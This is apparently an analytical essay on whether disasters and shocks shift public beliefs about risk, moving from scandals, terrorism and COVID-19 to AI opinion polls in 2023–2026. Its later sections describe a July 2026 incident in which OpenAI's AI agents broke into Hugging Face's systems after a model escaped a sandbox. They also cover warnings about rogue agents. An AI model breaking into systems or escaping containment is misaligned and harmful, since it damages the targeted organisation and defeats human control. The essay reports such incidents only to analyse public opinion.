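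Culpepper, Lee and Shandler (2026), in *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream*, ran an experiment in France, Germany, Britain and the United States to test the effect of a corporate scandal. In March 2023 they surveyed people about their politics and their views on regulating technology companies. Ten days later they invited the same people back and randomly assigned each to read one of two articles. One described the 2018 scandal in which Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, gained access to private information on as many as 87 million Facebook users. The other was a neutral article about a familiar retailer, such as Office Depot. In all, 3,986 people completed both surveys.

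The scandal article raised anger by 1.58 points on a five-point scale. It raised salience, measured by how important technology regulation was to people personally, by 0.44 points. Support for stricter regulation rose by 0.32 points in the United States and 0.10 in Britain. People on the left and right reacted about equally. Among centrists and conservatives who read the article, the share who strongly supported regulation rose from 36% to 50%. That comparison is with their own earlier answers, not with people who read about a retailer, so the article may not explain all of the rise.

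Culpepper and colleagues attribute more than 99% of these effects to anger, which is probably too high. They randomly assigned which article people read, but not how angry people became, so the effect of anger is hard to separate from the effect of learning what the company did. By their own coefficients, anger would account for about 0.31 points of the rise in salience (1.58 × 0.194), or 70%. The article also reported that Facebook had escaped legal liability, which could make people want stricter rules whatever they thought of the original scandal.

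The experiment did not measure how long the effects lasted, but the scandal was already five years old and had been major news in all four countries. If the original coverage had permanently changed people's views, one more article should have added little. This suggests that either much of the first reaction had faded or many participants had missed the story in 2018.

The article had less effect on people who already agreed with its message. It raised support for regulation by 0.32 points among those who had felt little anger at technology companies beforehand, and by 0.13 points among those who had felt a lot. But readers also needed some way to make sense of it. In a separate analysis, the article did not shift the attitudes of people who did not already dislike the companies and could not learn anything new from it. An event may therefore have the most influence on people who can see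 what it implies but have not yet reached that conclusion. This could help explain the puzzling results on extreme weather and beliefs about climate change.

### Harm that could happen again

*Event-Driven Changes in Homeland Security Risk Perception* (Lundberg, 2026) used surveys from 2016 to compare concern about ten hazards, including terrorism, natural hazards and cyber threats, before and after major events. Terrorist attacks, such as the Orlando nightclub shooting that June, raised concern significantly. Natural hazards had less effect.

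Unlike a hurricane, a terrorist attack has an obvious culprit. A successful attack may also encourage others to try, whereas hurricanes come every year, so one more adds little to what people know about how common they are. Either or both of these differences could explain Lundberg's result, and the comparison cannot separate them. The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, so they were not a representative sample of Americans. A single year also contains few major events.

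Research on failed attacks provides better evidence that people respond to the prospect of a repeat. *Evolving Risk Perceptions About Near-Miss Terrorist Events* found that people's estimates of the risk of a similar attack fell over time, partly because the attempt came to seem further from success. The perceived risk of terrorism in general fell more slowly, and further attempts raised it again. People also found a near miss hard to judge without other attempts to compare it with, so two people who knew of different earlier attempts could rate the same event differently.

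A series of near misses may change beliefs more than a single one could, because each helps people interpret the others. A disaster can also leave beliefs unchanged when people decide that it could happen again, but not where they live, as many in Britain did about the tsunami at Fukushima.

### Competition for attention

A disaster may have less effect when people are preoccupied with another one. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing*, a 2026 article, used Google searches to measure public interest in 18 hurricanes over a year. Six came before the COVID-19 pandemic, six during it and six after it. Interest was significantly lower during the pandemic and stayed lower afterwards. The article attributes this to political polarization and a flood of information and misinformation. It argues that these have weakened the power of events and of the stories people tell about them.

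If the pandemic had only drawn attention away from the hurricanes, interest should have recovered once it was over. The continued decline is more consistent with a lasting numbness, but it could have other causes. Each period included only six storms, and hurricanes differ greatly in where they strike and how much damage they do. People may also have started looking for storm news somewhere other than Google. Above all, searches measure attention rather than belief.

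A disaster could also change minds without leading to the policy people want. In *Defocusing Disasters*, Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet (2026) built a mathematical model in which a climate disaster makes people more aware of the danger but also destroys output and uses up public money on rebuilding. Their theoretical result is that policy to limit climate change slows down if the strain on the budget is large enough, even though people are more worried.

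### COVID-19

COVID-19 got a lot of attention. It has killed more than a million Americans, and most people caught it. But it lasted for years, which gave people time to disagree about what it meant. DeLeo and colleagues classify crises by how fast the harm builds up and how long it continues, and they count COVID-19 as both fast and long. They expected such crises to offer several opportunities to change policy. But the eleven COVID-19 laws Congress passed between March and August 2020 mostly provided relief, and none tried to reform institutions to prevent another pandemic.

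Worry about infectious disease rose sharply and then fell. In March 2020, 79% of Americans called the spread of infectious diseases a major threat to the country, 27 points more than during the 2014 Ebola outbreak, according to HSToday. Science & Enterprise reports that the share had fallen to 57% two years later, about five points above the 2014 level. It gives the 2020 figure as 76%, so the fall was between 19 and 22 points. Pew Research Center's *Spread of infectious diseases as a threat* (2025) describes a similar decline in nearly all the high-income countries it surveyed. In Germany, the share who saw a major threat fell from 55% in 2020 to 49% in 2022 and 28% in 2025. Median concern was 85% in middle-income countries and 53% in high-income ones.

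Worry about COVID-19 itself fell further. In July 2020, 67% of Americans considered it a major threat to the population's health, according to Fox News, and in October 2024, 21% did. Much of this decline was reasonable, because vaccines and earlier infections had made the disease less deadly. The decline in worry about infectious disease generally is harder to justify this way, since immunity to one virus gives little protection against a new one.

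Mahoning Matters' *How likely is a new pandemic in the future* reports a 2025 survey in which 69% of Americans thought a widespread outbreak of a new disease was somewhat or very likely within ten years. Axios (2025) found that two-thirds did not think the country was adequately prepared for another pandemic or health crisis. We would need answers to the same questions from before 2020 to know how much of this was due to COVID-19. But the surveys suggest that people can expect a disaster without being very worried about it.

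Americans' support for preparing for future pandemics rose four years after COVID-19 began. In March 2025, YouGov found that 50% wanted the country to do more to prepare, up from 35% in June 2024, and only 4% wanted it to do less. COVID-19 is unlikely to have caused such a late rise. YouGov asked whether the country should do more than it is doing, so the answers depend partly on what people think of the government. Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden as president between the two polls, and 71% of Democrats wanted more preparation, compared with 31% of Republicans. Bird flu, which was also in the news, may have contributed.

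Party loyalty strongly affected how Americans interpreted the pandemic. *5 Years Later* (Tyson, Lipka and Deane, 2025) reports that almost identical shares of Republicans and Democrats thought they had caught COVID-19. Yet 80% of Republicans said the news media had exaggerated its risks, compared with about 30% of Democrats. In late 2024, most Democrats described COVID-19 as worse than a cold or flu, while about six in ten Republicans said it was no worse.

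At the beginning of the pandemic, most Republicans and most Democrats supported the new restrictions on gatherings and businesses. Republicans then became increasingly critical, and the share who approved of how public health officials had responded fell by 58 points between spring 2020 and early 2022. The share of Republicans who were confident that scientists act in the public interest fell from 85% in April 2020 to 61% in October 2023, while the share of all Americans fell from 87% to 73%. Republicans and Democrats may have disagreed partly because they valued health, schooling and individual choice differently, and not just because they followed their party's leaders. Official advice also changed so often that, two years into the pandemic, 60% of Americans said they felt confused.

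The pandemic may have left Americans less willing to protect themselves in one respect. Tyson and colleagues note that support for requiring children to have the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to attend public school had fallen 12 points by March 2023, almost entirely because Republicans had turned against the requirement. Large majorities still thought the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks.

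Worry about infectious disease also fell in Germany and other rich countries, which American party politics cannot explain. The fall there looks more like the usual decline after a disaster. In the United States, partisanship mainly affected what people concluded from the pandemic and what they wanted the government to do. According to a Fox News summary of the Pew results, 40% of Americans thought the country would handle the next health emergency better, 16% worse, and 43% about the same.

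### The disasters nobody remembers

Famous disasters make disasters in general seem more likely to change public beliefs than they are. People remember Chernobyl and the *Exxon Valdez* partly because so much seemed to follow from them, and they forget accidents that changed nothing. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 accidents change public beliefs, and that historians remember 16 of those 20 but only 4 of the other 980. Then 80% of the remembered accidents changed beliefs, compared with 2% of all accidents.

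News outlets do not select events by how much harm the events cause. UC Davis' *What Is a Media Storm* describes research by the political scientist Amber Boydstun and her colleagues into why some events receive a surge of coverage and very similar ones do not. Boydstun began with the murder of George Floyd by a police officer in 2020. The video was shocking, but she saw no underlying difference between this case and the many other killings of unarmed Black men by police, almost none of which received comparable coverage. A list of events that led the news therefore leaves out most of the events that could have been on it.

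In a large study, *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by starting from a global disaster database. They used records of 10,976 floods, storms and other natural hazards to work out whether each of 85 countries had suffered more than usual between 2007 and 2011. They then assessed whether each country's policies for reducing disaster risk improved in the following years, using governments' own ratings of their progress on 22 activities.

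Neither the number of disasters nor their severity was associated with better policy. Most countries reported some improvement, but those hit unusually hard improved no more than the rest, and if anything slightly less. Chile and Japan had similar disasters by this measure, yet Chile reported a large improvement and Japan hardly any. Someone who studied only Chile would probably conclude that disasters lead to reform.

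This is good evidence that disasters do not usually change policy, though an average across thousands of floods and storms could hide a few that had a large effect. Governments may also have rated themselves too highly, and the study did not measure public beliefs.

A fair test of whether events change public beliefs about risk would start from a list compiled for another purpose, such as a disaster database or accident investigators' files. Researchers would decide in advance how much harm, or how narrow an escape, an event needed to qualify. They would then choose events at random within each type and size, so that the sample included enough large ones, and look at news coverage and polls only afterwards.

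Polls can introduce the same bias, because pollsters often start asking about a hazard only after it becomes news. Gallup's series on ozone, for example, began four years after the report of the ozone hole. A better survey would ask about a fixed list of hazards every month, whether or not anything had happened. Lundberg's ten hazards are a small version of such a list. The survey would need to continue for at least a year or two after each event for researchers to distinguish a temporary change from a lasting one. They could then compare the sampled events with randomly chosen dates.

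## What has moved public beliefs about AI?

Americans became much more worried about artificial intelligence between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, after ChatGPT was released, although there had been no disaster. Their worry then stayed about the same for three years. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into another company's systems, and in September people in the AI industry issued a series of warnings. Polls since then have found Americans very wary of AI, but the few questions that pollsters asked both before and after July give weak and mixed evidence of a second jump in worry.

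### The step after ChatGPT

The most useful series comes from Pew Research Center (2026), which asks people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports the results for each year.

| Year | More excited | Equally both | More concerned | Lead of concern over excitement (points) |
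|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 45% | 37% | 19 |
| 2022 | 15% | 46% | 38% | 23 |
| 2023 | 10% | 36% | 52% | 42 |
| 2024 | 11% | 38% | 51% | 40 |
| 2025 | 10% | 38% | 50% | 40 |
| 2026 | 9% | 37% | 52% | 43 |

Concern rose by one point in the first year and by 14 in the second, and it has stayed within two points of that level since. This is an unusually clear step for opinion polls, though only two surveys came before it. Pew also worded the 2021 question a little differently. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, notes that the question gave a short definition and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs". The wording changed after 2021, so it can't explain a jump that came after 2022.

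OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that could answer questions and write essays in fluent English, on November 30, 2022. Pew ran that year's survey about two weeks later and found almost no change in concern about AI. The jump appeared in the next survey, in the summer of 2023, so concern could have risen in a single week or steadily over more than seven months.

In the same months that people were trying ChatGPT, OpenAI also released a stronger model, GPT-4. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and in May hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. ChatGPT probably made people pay attention to these warnings, much as the heat of 1988 helped put Hansen's testimony on the front pages. But annual polls can't show how much of the alarm came from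 the product and how much from the warnings.

Between 2022 and 2023, concern about AI rose by 13 points among adults under 30, by 14 among those aged 30 to 49, and by 16 in both older groups. Younger people were more likely to use ChatGPT, so if using it had caused the worry, their concern should have risen the most. This is a hint that the concern came more from hearing about AI in the news and from other people.

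ChatGPT is therefore a good example of a focusing event that did no visible damage. The share of people who were more excited than concerned fell by five points, even though ChatGPT mainly showed what the technology could do, which could equally have made people enthusiastic. The share who felt both equally fell by ten points, so most of the net change came from this middle group. In polls after Three Mile Island, opposition similarly grew partly because fewer people were undecided.

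Pew's question measures worry only relative to excitement. Someone could have moved from "equally" to "more concerned" by becoming less excited about AI, without becoming more afraid of it. The shift shows that the balance of people's feelings changed, but not that more people came to believe in a particular danger.

### What the plateau hides

Concern has been level since 2023 only in the national average. McClain and Park's figures by age show large changes in opposite directions.

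| More concerned than excited | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| Ages 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| Ages 50–64 | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| Ages 65 and over | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

From 2023 to 2026, concern rose by 13 points among the youngest adults and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. The two groups are roughly the same size, so the changes almost cancelled out. Each age group has a larger margin of error than the whole sample, but both changes continued over several surveys in a row, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

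Most of the rise among young adults must have come from people changing their minds. The group aged 18 to 29 covers twelve years of birth, and two of those are replaced every two years. Even if the newcomers were 30 points more concerned than the people who had turned 30, that would add only

$$30 \times \frac{2}{12} = 5 \text{ points}$$

to the group's average, and concern rose by 16 points between 2024 and 2026. Adults under 30 show both shapes of change, a step in 2023 and then a slope from 2024.

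Fear for jobs is the most obvious possible cause of the slope. The share of Americans who thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Among adults under 30, it rose from 61% to 73%. Saad (2026) reports in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that the share of workers who worry that technology could make their own job obsolete rose seven points in a year, to 27%. No single event marks this change, so the fear seems to have built up gradually, whether from news of layoffs, experience at work or warnings from economists.

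But expectations of job losses and worry about AI did not always rise and fall together. People aged 50 to 64 became slightly more likely to expect fewer jobs (from 69% to 72%), while their concern about AI fell by nine points. Perhaps people near retirement expect the losses to affect others. Although 71% expect fewer jobs, 27% of workers fear for their own. Similarly, many people accept that radon is dangerous but don't think their own house has much of it.

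The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell between 2023 and 2025 and then rose again, while the worry Pew measured barely changed. In surveys by Gallup (2026) and Bentley University, that share was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in May 2026. Someone can think that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, as 52% did in 2026, and still feel more concerned than excited about it. The Gallup figures begin after ChatGPT's release, so they can't show whether the share who see AI as harmful on balance also jumped in early 2023.

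Gallup's figures had already risen by early May 2026, two months before the break-in. Someone comparing a poll from 2025 with one from the autumn of 2026 might mistakenly attribute that rise to the break-in.

Familiarity with AI does not seem to have reassured Americans overall. A Quinnipiac University release from March 2026, which Roser cites, describes Americans using AI more while their views of it became more negative. Within a single survey, though, people who don't use AI are usually more negative about it than people who do. In March, YouGov (2026) found that 47% of Americans expected AI's effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative, compared with 62% of those who had seen AI used but had never used it themselves. Using AI may make people more comfortable with it, but it's at least as likely that people who dislike AI avoid it.

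### Who worries about human extinction?

In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would cause the end of the human race, the most dramatic danger AI researchers warn about. It found that 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, or 46% in all. In YouGov's later polls, after the first wave of publicity, the total had fallen to 37% by March 2025 and then partly recovered to 43% in June 2025, even though no AI disaster had happened in between.

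The national totals don't show a growing political divide in concern about AI ending humanity. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% by September 2026. Liberals make up roughly a quarter of American adults, so a 19-point rise among them would raise the national figure by only about five points if nobody else changed their view.

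The one-sided change suggests that politics affected how people interpreted the evidence, as it did with climate change and COVID-19. If people were only learning from new evidence, conservatives should have become at least a little more concerned too. Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, and *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that only 31% of adults approve of how he is dealing with AI. Liberals may have come to associate AI with an administration they oppose. But the YouGov comparison covers only two dates, so it can't show whether liberals' concern rose before or after he took office, or before or after the July break-in.

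AI is still less partisan than those other issues in some ways. In the same poll, by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. Asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither.

YouGov's extinction question is also hard to interpret. A commenter in *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that people may say they are "very concerned" either because they think extinction is likely or because it would be terrible, however unlikely. The first reason is a belief about risk, while the second is closer to worry. A follow-up YouGov poll found that at least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more people than AI did, so some respondents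 may be expressing general unease about the future.

In a few small surveys that asked people to name threats to humanity without mentioning AI, so as not to put the idea into their heads, the share who named it rose from 7% to 24% in recent years. But many people who accept the danger when a pollster describes it evidently don't have it in mind beforehand.

### Before and after the break-in

The break-in of July 2026 resembles the accidents in earlier sections more than ChatGPT's release does, because it was sudden and unusual and showed that worse harm was possible. OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot", a term in debates on AI for an incident short of catastrophe that could make people take a larger danger seriously. The news was public by August, when METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published an investigation.

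The warnings peaked in mid-September. On September 16, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) described a poll that followed warnings from industry figures, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* referred to a series of warnings that week. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) introduced its results by mentioning recent warnings about rogue AI agents.

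Testing whether any of this changed opinion requires polls that asked the same question shortly before July and again afterwards, and there are few of these. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed a panel of Americans in February and March and again in June and July, keeping 93% of the original group. That makes it one of the best surveys of the year, but its second round ended on July 19, probably before most people had heard of the break-in.

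| Pollster | Answer | Earlier survey | Later survey | Can it test the July break-in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited | 50% (June 2025) | 52% (June 2026) | No, it ended too early |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | 39% (May 2026) | No, it ended too early |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Negative impact | 42% (February–March 2026) | 39% (June–July 2026) | No, but it gives a baseline |
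| Quinnipiac University Poll | More harm than good in day-to-day life | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) | Yes |

Quinnipiac's comparison is the best available, and it shows no increase. The pollster interviewed 1,397 adults in March and 1,202 between September 24 and 27. With samples of that size, the true change could plausibly have been between a fall of six points and a rise of two, and weighting the answers makes that range somewhat wider. A large jump like the one in 2023 is very unlikely.

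However, the question may have missed the effect of this event because it was about what AI will do in people's day-to-day lives. Someone could hear that AI agents had broken into a company's computers, become more afraid of losing control of the technology, and still expect the AI on their phone to be as convenient and as annoying as before. Similarly, after Three Mile Island, the share of Americans who called nuclear plants "not so safe" hardly changed, while support for building more fell sharply.

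Other pollsters found some movement. In two Reuters/Ipsos polls a month apart, the share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative impact rose from 36% to 39%, though a three-point difference can easily be chance in polls of about a thousand people. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in interviews from September 18 to 21, within days of the warnings.

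The YouGov and Quinnipiac results could both be right. The polls asked about different things, and a warning about rogue agents is more likely to change people's concern about serious risks than their expectations of daily life. Quinnipiac also calls random telephone numbers, while YouGov questions people who have chosen to join its panel. Roser leaves such opt-in polls out of his comparison because they can be badly wrong. One opt-in poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 thought the Holocaust was a myth, while the figure was 3% in Pew's randomly recruited panel. This is less of a problem for trends, since a constant bias doesn't create a change, but it is a reason to give Quinnipiac more weight where the two polls differ.

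In September, Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. In March, YouGov had found 41% concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race. The difference in wording could account for much or all of the gap, so the two polls don't establish that concern surged in those six months. YouGov's question did not mention AI by name, and it is easier to be concerned that something "could potentially threaten" survival than that it will end the human race.

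Roser describes the 73% as people who believe there is a risk, which is fair if the risk can be small. In a poll of registered voters a few months earlier, 27% said extinction because of AI was likely.

Even after the news, the public was more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about autonomous AI agents doing so (33%), according to the September Quinnipiac poll. Still, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Such fears may have been less common before July, but without an earlier survey we can only guess how large any change was.

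### Why the causes can't be separated

Suppose that an ideal poll had found a clear rise in belief between March and September. It would still have been hard to say what caused it. If opinion was already drifting by $b$ points a month, and the incident, the warnings and the election campaign changed it by $I$, $W$ and $C$ points, the total change over six months would be

$$\Delta = 6b + I + W + C.$$

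One comparison gives only one value of $\Delta$ (−2 for Quinnipiac), which is not enough to determine four unknowns. The break-in could have raised the figure by three points while something else lowered it by five. It could also have raised the figure in August, with the effect gone by late September, and polls six months apart would not show that rise.

More frequent polls would have helped separate the effects of the incident, the warnings and the campaign. A survey in early July would have measured opinion just before the incident, and one at the end of August would have come after the news but before the main warnings. Surveys in late September and December could have shown whether any change lasted through the warnings and the end of the campaign. Instead, most of the published polls are from the second half of September, when all three influences were present.

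Even then, the effects of the incident and the warnings might not be separable. The warnings were partly about rogue agents, and the break-in gave the public a recent example of one. The same warning may have been more convincing in 2026 than in 2025, when it would have sounded like science fiction. If so, it makes no sense to divide the effect between them, just as it makes no sense to divide the British boycott of spray cans between the ozone hole and the research that explained it.

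Researchers cannot compare affected places with unaffected ones, as they do with heat waves, because news of the break-in reached the whole country. Pollsters could compare people who had heard about it with people who had not, but those who follow AI news probably already had different opinions.

Other countries offer a rough comparison with the United States, since people there heard the warnings but were not in the middle of the American election campaign. YouGov's headline describes Britons as increasingly worried, which suggests that the campaign was not the only cause of worry in the United States. But British concern may also have been rising for years, for the same reasons as concern among young Americans.

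The American campaign probably affected how people answered. Candidates who talk about AI give voters reasons to worry about it and show them where their own party stands. The gap between the parties was wide by late September, when AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. The gap was much smaller in Pew's June survey, in which 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. These surveys don't prove that the parties moved apart over the summer, because they asked different questions, and Republicans could be worried about AI and still want it to develop fast enough to stay ahead of China.

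### Belief without salience

Even people who think AI may destroy humanity rarely treat it as a political priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted for the magazine The Argument between May 29 and June 3. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two issues.

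Allowing for rounding, these figures imply that voters who thought AI would probably kill everyone were hardly more likely than other voters to call it a top issue. If 27% expected extinction and 25% expected it without ranking AI in their top two issues, only about 2% of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI that high. They make up about 7% of those who expected extinction. The other 4% of voters who ranked AI in their top two came from the 73% who did not expect extinction, or about 5% of that group.

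Some of them may have given the pollster an answer they had never thought about and would not act on. Others may expect extinction so far in the future that grocery prices matter more this year, or think that no vote could prevent it. Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. As evidence, they pointed out that voters oppose banning automation in most industries but support a ban in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI.

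Yank-Jacobs feared that only a crisis would make AI a priority, and Jain drew a comparison with abortion. Polls had long suggested that overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court decision that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but it wasn't clear how much it would hurt Republicans until the Court did it in 2022. The comparison is useful, but it shows only that voters can quickly come to care more about an issue when a policy changes people's legal rights. The July break-in was a more concrete danger than any before it, but it changed very little in most voters' lives.

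AI was still well down voters' list of priorities in the November 3 election. An AP-NORC survey from October 8 to 12, reported in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), asked people which issues were among the most important to their vote.

| Issue | Named it among the most important |
|---|---|
| The economy | 85% |
| Cost of living | 84% |
| Health care | 69% |
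| The Iran war | 64% |
| Artificial intelligence | 35% |

The 6% in June and the 35% in October are not comparable measures of salience. Voters in the June poll could choose only two issues. People in the October poll named more than three of these five on average, so they could name AI without it being near the top of their list.

AI ranked behind other concerns when pollsters made voters choose among issues. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten named the state of democracy. That leaves roughly 30% for everything else, including health care and a war. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, likewise found the economy, health care and the Iran war at the top. AI may well have become more important to voters between June and November, but no pollster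 seems to have asked them the same question at both times, and any increase was too small to make AI a leading issue.

Many voters did care about one part of the subject, the construction of data centers, which are the large buildings that house the computers AI runs on. In Gallup's October survey of registered voters, 30% said this construction was extremely important to their vote for Congress, compared with 47% for the war with Iran. Quinnipiac found in September that 72% of Americans opposed building an AI data center in their community and 21% supported it. Tamilla Triantoro, a Quinnipiac professor who worked on the poll, told reporters that AI faces a test of public acceptance when it acquires a physical location.

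A proposed data center has a site, a builder and a date for the planning meeting, so opponents know whom to blame and what to do about it. For most people, the danger that AI agents might escape human control has none of these. New Jersey residents made a similar distinction when they ignored natural radon but fought the state's plan to bring in soil that gave off the gas. Someone who organizes against a data center may be thinking about electricity bills or noise and have no opinion about extinction.

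People support limits on AI when a pollster suggests them, even though the issue has low salience. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 91% thought it important for the country to establish guardrails, and 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Offered four options for the pace of development, 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% chose slowing down. AP-NORC found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and a quarter at about the right pace.

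Agreeing with a safety standard in a survey commits no one to anything, and few of these people would decide their vote on it. Distrust of the companies probably explains some of the support. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and people can want outside checks on a company they distrust without having a view on how dangerous its product is. Strong opinions about AI are also mostly negative. In an October survey by Ipsos for ABC News and the *Washington Post*, which Roser includes in his comparison, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good.

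## Would a slowdown without AI incidents move public understanding?

Many people who worry about AI expect the public to take the danger seriously only after something goes badly wrong. That expectation leads to a skeptical argument about slowing AI development. If public beliefs about risk change mainly after shocks, and a slowdown makes shocks rarer, people would learn little from a slowdown in which nothing went wrong. They might even conclude that the danger had been exaggerated.

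A slowdown without AI incidents could make the public complacent, because an incident can persuade people whom warnings did not. But people also react to events that harm nobody, AI systems already in use could still fail during a slowdown, and the slowdown itself would be major news. The risk of complacency depends on what developers stop doing and whether anyone explains why.

### Does the shock have to be a disaster?

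Public beliefs about risk can change without a shock, and Americans came to accept the danger of smoking without a disaster. Shocks plausibly change beliefs fastest, but a demonstration like ChatGPT or an official report like the Surgeon General's can be enough of a shock. Experts could keep publishing reports during a slowdown.

AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists events that activists used to argue that a technology was dangerous, and grades the harm each one did. The amount of harm is a poor predictor of the response. Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, harmed nobody, but AI Impacts links the news of her cloning in 1997 to growing opposition to genetically modified organisms. That opposition rose by ten points or more in many European countries between 1996 and 1999. COVID-19 killed millions of people and may have come from a laboratory, but it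 led to no significant change in policy on risky virus research.

AI Impacts also links the European reaction against genetic modification to mad cow disease. Genetic modification did not cause the disease, so people may draw conclusions about a technology from unrelated events. The list contains events that people remember, so it is useless for estimating how often events matter. At least one entry is also questionable, because AI Impacts counts the Vienna Convention as a result of the ozone hole, although governments signed it two months before scientists reported the hole. Still, the list shows that a shock can influence people without hurting anyone.

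The best evidence for the skeptical side comes from focus groups in the summer of 2026. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes how conservative and liberal Americans reacted to scripts about the dangers of AI. The July script argued that people should worry about a catastrophe because AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of one. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Participants then stopped dismissing catastrophic risks as scaremongering.

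Most of the August participants had not heard of the break-in before, so the explanation persuaded them, weeks after the event. Campaigners could have given the same explanation during a slowdown. The first round of groups also supported all six safety policies in the script, whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. The rounds are hard to compare because Engagious also changed other parts of the script, and it reports neither scores nor the number of participants.

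Incidents also seem to attract attention that warnings do not. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that search data showed almost no interest in "AI regulation" during the expert warnings of 2023. Searches rose in late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for campaign and policy groups, also tested messages on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, and existential risk had the least. But the chatbots in the suicide stories were already in wide use, so a pause in training new models would not have prevented the harm.

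### What would a slowdown stop?

A "slowdown" could mean two different policies. Developers could stop training more powerful models while everyone keeps using existing ones, or governments could limit where and how people use AI. Limits on use would prevent many failures of current systems, while a pause in training would prevent few.

Suppose existing systems cause two incidents a year that make national news, and new models would cause two more a year. If incidents happen independently and at random, the chance of a year without any is $e^{-\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the expected number per year.

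| Policy | Expected incidents in a year | Chance of a quiet year |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 4 | 2% |
| Pause in training only | 2 | 14% |
| Pause in training and 90% less use of AI | 0.2 | 82% |

On these numbers, a calm year is unlikely unless governments also severely restrict the use of AI. The true rates could be higher or lower, and they would probably change during a pause. Developers would have more time to fix faults in existing systems, but users might give those systems riskier work. Incidents can also happen inside the companies. The model that broke into Hugging Face escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it, so limits on public use might not have stopped it.

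But everyday failures may teach people little about the larger danger. In a 2023 field experiment, about 1,500 American online workers learned that either an algorithm or a staff member had chosen their task. Those whose task an algorithm had chosen were less satisfied and put in less effort, but their views on whether governments should use algorithms did not change. People often keep personal experiences separate from their political opinions unless somebody connects the two.

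Past incidents could also still serve as examples during a slowdown. Memories of the July break-in will fade, as memories of floods do, but the focus groups suggest that hearing about it can still persuade people who missed the news.

### What would people infer from the slowdown itself?

A slowdown would be a quiet period, but it would also be news. Even a proposal for one can make headlines. On September 15, 2026, *AI leaders call for a slowdown* (Foster, 2026) covered an essay in which Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that AI development was advancing at an unsafe pace. If the leading companies stopped training new models, there would be far more coverage, and journalists would ask why they had stopped.

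What people learned from a slowdown without AI incidents would depend on the reason given for it. The Chinese news report *模型失控引发监管讨论升级，超千名从业者联名签署公开信* (张, 2026) describes an open letter signed in July by 1,178 people who work in AI. The signers asked for tools to control the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems build their successors, but not for an immediate slowdown. They warned that progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave a different reason for a possible slowdown, saying that society may need time to adapt to new capabilities.

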